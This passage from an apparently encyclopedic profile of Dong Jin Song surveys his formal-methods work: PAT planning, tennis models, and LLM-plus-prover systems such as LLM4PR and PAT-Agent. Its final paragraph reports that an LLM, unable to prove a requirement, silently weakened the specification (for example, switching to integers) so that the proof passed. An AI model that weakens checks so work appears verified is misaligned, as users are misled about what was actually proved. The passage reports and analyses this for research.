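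They had in mind a vehicle that would stay under water for up to six months, survey the sea and report only now and then. It might meet strong currents, fishing boats or hostile craft, and would have to decide by itself which of its goals were still worth pursuing.

GRAVITAS makes these plans with PAT. PAT searches for a path to a state in which the vehicle has achieved its goals, rather than for a counterexample, and that path is the plan. The group describes the mission as a hierarchy of goals and tasks, which GRAVITAS translates automatically into PAT's modelling language. Each goal has a reward and each resource has a cost, so PAT can look for the most worthwhile plan.

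Suppose the vehicle has 10 units of battery and needs 2 to return. Surveying site A takes 4 units and earns a reward of 5. Surveying site B takes 5 units and earns a reward of 7. Both surveys and the return would need 11 units, so the best plan is to survey B and go home. If a current then increases the battery needed to survey B to 9 units, that plan would also need 11, so the vehicle has to survey A instead.

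GRAVITAS runs this kind of reasoning in a loop. It reads the sensors, updates its model of the vehicle and the surroundings, and tests whether the current plan still works. If it doesn't, PAT produces a new one. PAT can also check safety properties of the planning model, such as that the vehicle never hits an obstacle and can always reach the recovery area. PAT plans only the main steps, and a separate program turns them into detailed instructions for the hardware.

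If the sensors miss a fishing net, a plan that steers the vehicle into it can still pass PAT's checks. The 2018 paper described a system still under development and reported no trial results, so it showed how the planning would work but not how well the vehicle would perform at sea.

### Tennis as a Markov decision process

Dong had been applying PAT's probability features to sport since at least 2015, when he, Sun Jun and three others published *Sports Strategy Analytics Using Probabilistic Reasoning*. A Markov decision process suits tennis because a player chooses each shot but cannot be sure of the result.

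Suppose a server can aim wide or down the middle. A wide first serve goes in 60% of the time and then wins the point 75% of the time. One down the middle goes in 65% of the time and then wins 70%. After a miss, the second serve wins half the points. The chances of winning the point are

wide: 0.60 × 0.75 + 0.40 × 0.50 = 0.65

middle: 0.65 × 0.70 + 0.35 × 0.50 = 0.63

A full model follows the score from point to point. With these numbers, a player who always serves wide wins about 83% of service games, and one who always serves down the middle wins about 79%. PAT can calculate such limits, and an analyst can then change one number, for instance to represent a better second serve, and see how much the match would change.

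This small model assumes fixed probabilities, but an opponent who notices that every serve goes wide will move across, and the 75% will fall. Any two players have also played only a limited number of points against each other, so the estimates used in a model may be rough.

According to the NUS Computing staff page, Dong's models have helped professional players prepare for matches, "beating the world's best". The page names no players, opponents or matches, so readers cannot judge from it how much the analysis contributed.

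Dong gave a talk on this work, "Event Strategy Analytics", at the Sydney safety conference in June 2017. Jiang Kan, one of his doctoral students, presented a project at ICFEM 2018 that combined probabilistic model checking with deep learning, and in 2023 co-wrote a paper on tennis tactics with Dong and Hóu. Dong also founded ISACE, an international conference series on sports analytics.

### Honours

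Dong became a fellow of Engineers Australia, the country's professional body for engineers, in 2018. The year before, he gave its annual informatics lecture in Brisbane, on model checking and event analytics. In 2020 NUS gave him its University Research Recognition Award, and the citation covered both PAT and Silas.

The same year, he shared an ACM SIGSOFT Distinguished Paper Award at the International Conference on Software Engineering. Neither his CV nor his staff page identifies the winning paper.

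## Language models, formal methods and current positions, 2023 to 2026

Dong was deputy head of the computer science department at the National University of Singapore (NUS) in 2023 and 2024, according to his NUS homepage. In August 2026 he was still a professor there and taught courses on formal methods and automated software validation, according to the NUS staff page. The page also lists a 2024 Singapore Cyber Grand Challenge award and a 2025 first prize in the research prototype competition at ChinaSoft, the China Computer Federation's software conference, but doesn't name the winning projects.

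By then much of his research concerned large language models (LLMs), AI systems trained to predict and generate text and code. Unlike the decision trees in Silas, an LLM consists of billions of numerical weights, so Dong and his colleagues mostly check its output, such as a program, a formal model or an answer.

Several of these colleagues had worked with Dong for years, including Sun Jun, Zhé Hóu and Sun Jing. Yun Lin of Shanghai Jiao Tong University had been writing papers with him since at least 2017, on subjects from debugging to detecting phishing websites. Among the newer collaborators, Yufan Cai and Xinyue Zuo at NUS led work on two of the main LLM systems. Yedi Zhang had worked with him on verifying neural networks whose weights use fewer bits to save memory.

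### The argument for combining the two

*Trustworthy AI Agents Require the Integration of Large Language Models* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2025) makes the case for this work and appeared at the International Conference on Machine Learning. Dong was the last of twelve authors, who also included Sun Jun, Sun Jing and Hóu, so the paper gives a joint position.

Their argument starts from hallucination, the tendency of LLMs to produce plausible but false statements. Training rewards an LLM for likely text, which is often but not always true. Formal methods can guarantee that a conclusion follows from its premises, but they take expertise and a lot of computing time. An LLM can do the laborious work of writing models and proofs, and a checker can catch the LLM's mistakes.

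The submitted version of *Trustworthy AI Agents Require the Integration of Large Language Models* illustrates this with PAT. The task was to design a car's locking system so that nobody could lock the key inside. The group asked GPT-4o to write a formal model from a description. The model let an owner who was near the car with the key leave the key inside whether or not the door was open, so the key could end up in a car that was already locked. PAT found a sequence of steps leading to that state. Given the sequence, the LLM added the condition that the door must be open and changed the rule for locking the door so that the owner must either be near the car with the key or be in the car. PAT then confirmed that the key could never be locked inside.

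Zhang and colleagues called combining LLMs with formal methods necessary, not just useful, and rejected four alternatives: reasoning in natural language, rule-based expert systems, LLMs alone and formal methods alone. An LLM that looks up documents before answering, for example, may get more facts right but can still draw the wrong conclusion from them.

Whether the combination is necessary depends on what "trustworthy" means. If it means that an agent's actions are guaranteed to be correct, some kind of proof is necessary almost by definition. But people usually trust doctors and accountants on weaker grounds, such as training and a good record, and extensive testing might provide similar grounds for trusting an AI agent. The case for proof is strongest where a single failure would do serious harm.

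Formal methods can also help test an LLM's knowledge. Zhang and colleagues proposed taking facts from a database, deriving new ones by fixed rules and asking the LLM about them. If the database records that Changi is in Singapore and that Singapore is in Asia, a rule derives that Changi is in Asia. Comparing the LLM's explanation with this derivation can show whether the LLM had a fact wrong or made a bad inference from correct facts.

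Proving in advance that an LLM will always behave well is much harder. The same input can produce different outputs, there are far too many possible inputs to search, and nobody has an exact description of good behaviour in open-ended conversation. Zhang and colleagues therefore favoured runtime monitoring, in which a program checks the LLM's behaviour against formal rules while the LLM runs. A monitor can catch a bad answer when it appears, but it can't guarantee that the next one will be good. Zhang, Dong and two co-authors took this approach in *RvLLM*, a 2025 paper at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS on using knowledge of a particular field to check LLMs.

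### What a solver cannot know

PAT found that the key could be locked inside the car because somebody had asked whether this could happen. A formal tool cannot supply requirements that people forget to specify.

Suppose Ann, Ben and Chen want to meet on a weekday. Ann is free on Monday and Tuesday, Ben on Tuesday and Wednesday, and Chen on Tuesday and Thursday. An LLM translates this for an SMT solver as

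free(Ann, Mon) ∧ free(Ann, Tue) ∧ free(Ben, Tue) ∧ free(Ben, Wed) ∧ free(Chen, Tue) ∧ free(Chen, Thu)

and asks for a day *d* on which

free(Ann, *d*) ∧ free(Ben, *d*) ∧ free(Chen, *d*)

The solver may return Monday, because the formulas don't rule out Ben and Chen being free then. The LLM has to add formulas for the days when each person is busy, such as ¬free(Ben, Mon). With all of these, the only possible answer is Tuesday.

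An expert system that treats everything unstated as false would have avoided this mistake. Zhang and colleagues considered that assumption too rigid for open-ended problems, where knowledge is usually incomplete. Without it, the person or LLM writing the formulas has to state what is false as well as what is true.

Both answers follow correctly from the formulas. The main objection to verifying AI agents is that a proof is only as good as its specification. An omission is much harder to see in hundreds of lines of logic than in three diaries, which anyone can check. If Tuesday is a public holiday and nobody has mentioned it, even the corrected formulas give the wrong day. Some aims, such as giving tactful advice or knowing when to interrupt somebody, may also have no exact specification.

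*Trustworthy AI Agents Require the Integration of Large Language Models* concedes much of this, accepting that "not all system aspects can be fully formalized", particularly in unpredictable environments, and that formal languages often can't express what natural language can. Zhang and colleagues reply that a hybrid offers a practical middle ground, in which LLMs suggest constraints and proofs and formal tools check them. To catch bad translations, they suggest having several LLMs criticise one another's formulas, generating test cases, and using solver errors to guide corrections. They also acknowledge that formal monitoring remains difficult to extend to properties such as factual consistency and adherence to ethical guidelines.

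These measures would probably catch the missing busy days, because a test with a known answer would fail. They would help less with aims that nobody can state exactly, because the critics and test writers would also need to know what the user wants. The reply therefore supports the claim that formal methods can make an agent more trustworthy in the parts of its work that have exact requirements, which is a narrower claim than the paper's title makes.

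### Building a program from its specification

Program refinement is a technique for turning an exact requirement into a program in small steps. Formal methods researchers had previously done this largely by hand. In *Towards Large Language Model Aided Program Refinement* (2024), Cai, Hou, Dong and colleagues introduced LLM4PR, a tool that uses an LLM to carry out the steps and a prover to check each one.

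One of their examples was a program for square roots. Given a number *N* ≥ 0 and a tolerance *e* > 0, the program must find *x* and *y* such that

*x*² ≤ *N* < *y*² and *y* ≤ *x* + *e*

The root then lies between *x* and *y*, which differ by at most *e*. The refinement goes as follows:

1. The LLM splits the task in two. The program will first find any *x* and *y* on either side of the root, and then bring them closer together.
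2. For the first part, the LLM proposes *x* = 0 and *y* = *N* + 1. The tool generates the condition 0 ≤ *N* < (*N* + 1)², and a prover confirms that it holds for every permitted *N*.
3. For the second part, the LLM proposes a loop that runs while *y* > *x* + *e*. Each round replaces *y* with the midpoint if the midpoint's square is greater than *N*, and otherwise replaces *x*. The prover confirms that *x*² ≤ *N* < *y*² still holds after either change.

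With *N* = 0.25 and *e* = 0.2, *x* and *y* start at 0 and 1.25. After three rounds they are 0.46875 and 0.625, on either side of the true root, 0.5.

When the group asked GPT-4 to write a square root program without this guidance, it used *N* as the upper limit of the search. That fails for numbers between 0 and 1. The root of 0.25, for example, is outside the range from 0 to 0.25. With refinement, the prover would have rejected this choice because it requires *N* < *N*², which is false for 0.25. The tool sends such failures back to the LLM, which tries again. After repeated failures, the tool returns to the previous step and tries a different approach.

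Cai and colleagues tested LLM4PR on HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python problems, and on EvalPlus, which has the same problems with more than 80 times as many tests on average. They could write formal specifications for 157 of the problems.

| System | Input | Problems | Passed HumanEval | Passed EvalPlus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Description | 164 | 145 | 128 |
| GPT-4 | Description and formal specification | 157 | 148 | 142 |
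| LLM4PR | Formal specification | 157 | 150 | 150 |

All 150 of LLM4PR's successful programs also passed the extra tests, while 17 of GPT-4's failed them when it had only a description. Much of the difference seems to come from the specifications, because only six of GPT-4's programs failed when it had those too. The step-by-step checking then added eight passing programs on EvalPlus. The comparison is not quite even, because the first row also includes the seven problems that the group could not formalize.

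The group checked all 157 specifications by hand and found that GPT-4 had translated 115 of them correctly, or 73%. Without this check, more than a quarter of the programs would have started from a faulty specification, and a prover could still have approved some of them. Cai and colleagues accepted that users must confirm the specification, since without a specification there is "no correctness to speak of". They also counted a program as partially correct when the tool could not prove that its loop would stop.

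Cai, Hou and colleagues (2025) presented another system, Refine4LLM, in *Automated program refinement* at the Symposium on Principles of Programming Languages (POPL) in Denver. It can also learn new refinement laws, the rules for when one step may replace another. They found that it produced more robust code than the systems they compared it with and reduced the time needed for refinement and verification. The experiments used GPT-4 Turbo, according to their tool page, *Refine4LLM*. The software combines an LLM with four automatic provers and Coq, a program for writing and checking proofs.

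### PAT-Agent and automatic repair

*PAT-Agent* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses two LLMs for autoformalization, the automatic translation of ordinary language into a formal specification or model. The first lists the system's constants, variables and actions, with the conditions for each action, and writes a detailed plan in English. The second translates the plan into PAT's modelling language, using a short syntax guide and the most similar example from a small database.

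The user separately describes the properties to check and states whether PAT should find each one valid or invalid. Expecting "invalid" is useful because a model in which nothing can happen satisfies every safety rule. In such a model of a car, the key never gets locked inside, but the car never starts either. The user can rule out this model by adding the property "the car never starts" and marking it invalid.

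If PAT's result differs from the one the user expects, PAT-Agent tries to repair the model. It examines the counterexample, prioritizes the actions closest to the violation and produces an instruction, such as tightening the condition for starting to drive. The LLM then edits the model and PAT checks it again. The loop stops after five attempts, because Zuo and colleagues found that further rounds brought little improvement. If none succeeds, the user receives the latest model and its counterexample.

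Zuo and colleagues tested PAT-Agent on 40 systems and found that it consistently outperformed LLMs that wrote the models directly. Both the planning and the repair contributed to the result. In a user study, people with little experience of formal methods built models through PAT-Agent's web interface. It shows variables and actions in tables and lets users construct properties from menus, so they can spot some translation errors without learning CSP.

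Automatic repair suits new designs better than existing ones. PAT had exposed the fault in Jiang's leader election protocol because the group modelled the pseudocode as written. A repair loop checking for exactly one leader would keep revising the model if it failed that check. It might add the missing instruction without anyone noticing that the published pseudocode lacked it. Someone checking an existing system would therefore need to compare the repaired model with the original.

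Zuo and Dong also wrote *Event-B Agent* (2026) with four others, on using an LLM agent to write and repair models in Event-B. That language describes a system as a set of events that change its data, and designers prove that every event preserves the conditions they have specified. Such proofs can cover systems with infinitely many states. *Formally-Verifiable and Human-Interpretable RTL Generation with LLM-Guided Stepwise Refinement* (2026), which applies refinement to digital circuit design, cites both this work and the POPL paper.

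Other 2026 papers by Dong describe systems that translate English requirements into linear temporal logic, write security rules, and test websites against descriptions in ordinary language. He has also recently looked for weaknesses in AI systems, including ways to corrupt the training data of programs that detect road lanes.

### An outside test of LLMs and provers

In *TrustedCode*, Danial and Khan (2026) of the University of Greenwich cited the position paper when explaining why industry had been slow to adopt formal methods. They tested how well Anthropic's LLM Claude Sonnet 4 could turn Python programs into verified ones. Their system has a loop similar to Dong's, in which a prover checks the LLM's output and the errors go back to the LLM, but they did not test any of his systems.

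The LLM first labels the types of data in the Python code. It then translates the program into WhyML, the language of the verification platform Why3, and writes a specification for it. If the proof fails, the LLM can try again, up to a total of ten attempts.

Danial and Khan used ten programs. Simple programs with if-else statements took an average of 1.5 attempts, those with for-loops took 4, and those with while-loops took 5.5. A program for adding up a list needed all ten attempts allowed, and bubble sort, a standard sorting method, remained unproved after ten.

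About half the errors came from gaps in knowledge, mostly about Why3's libraries, and the LLM sometimes referred to libraries that did not exist. Another 30% were syntax errors, and the rest concerned types and meaning. Many of these errors may be easy to prevent. Danial and Khan suggested adding information about the libraries to the prompt, much as PAT-Agent supplies a syntax guide and an example. Their test covered only ten short programs and one LLM, which was more than a year old by late 2026, so the error rates are weak evidence about newer models.

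Their other finding, which bears directly on the specification problem, was that the LLM fell back on the simplest specification available when it could not prove a complicated requirement. In the list-adding program, it replaced the loop with a recursive function, one that calls itself. In a binary search program, it had trouble translating Python's decimal numbers, tried real numbers without success and then used integers. The prover accepted that version, but a programmer who saw only that the proof had succeeded would not know that it was about integers.
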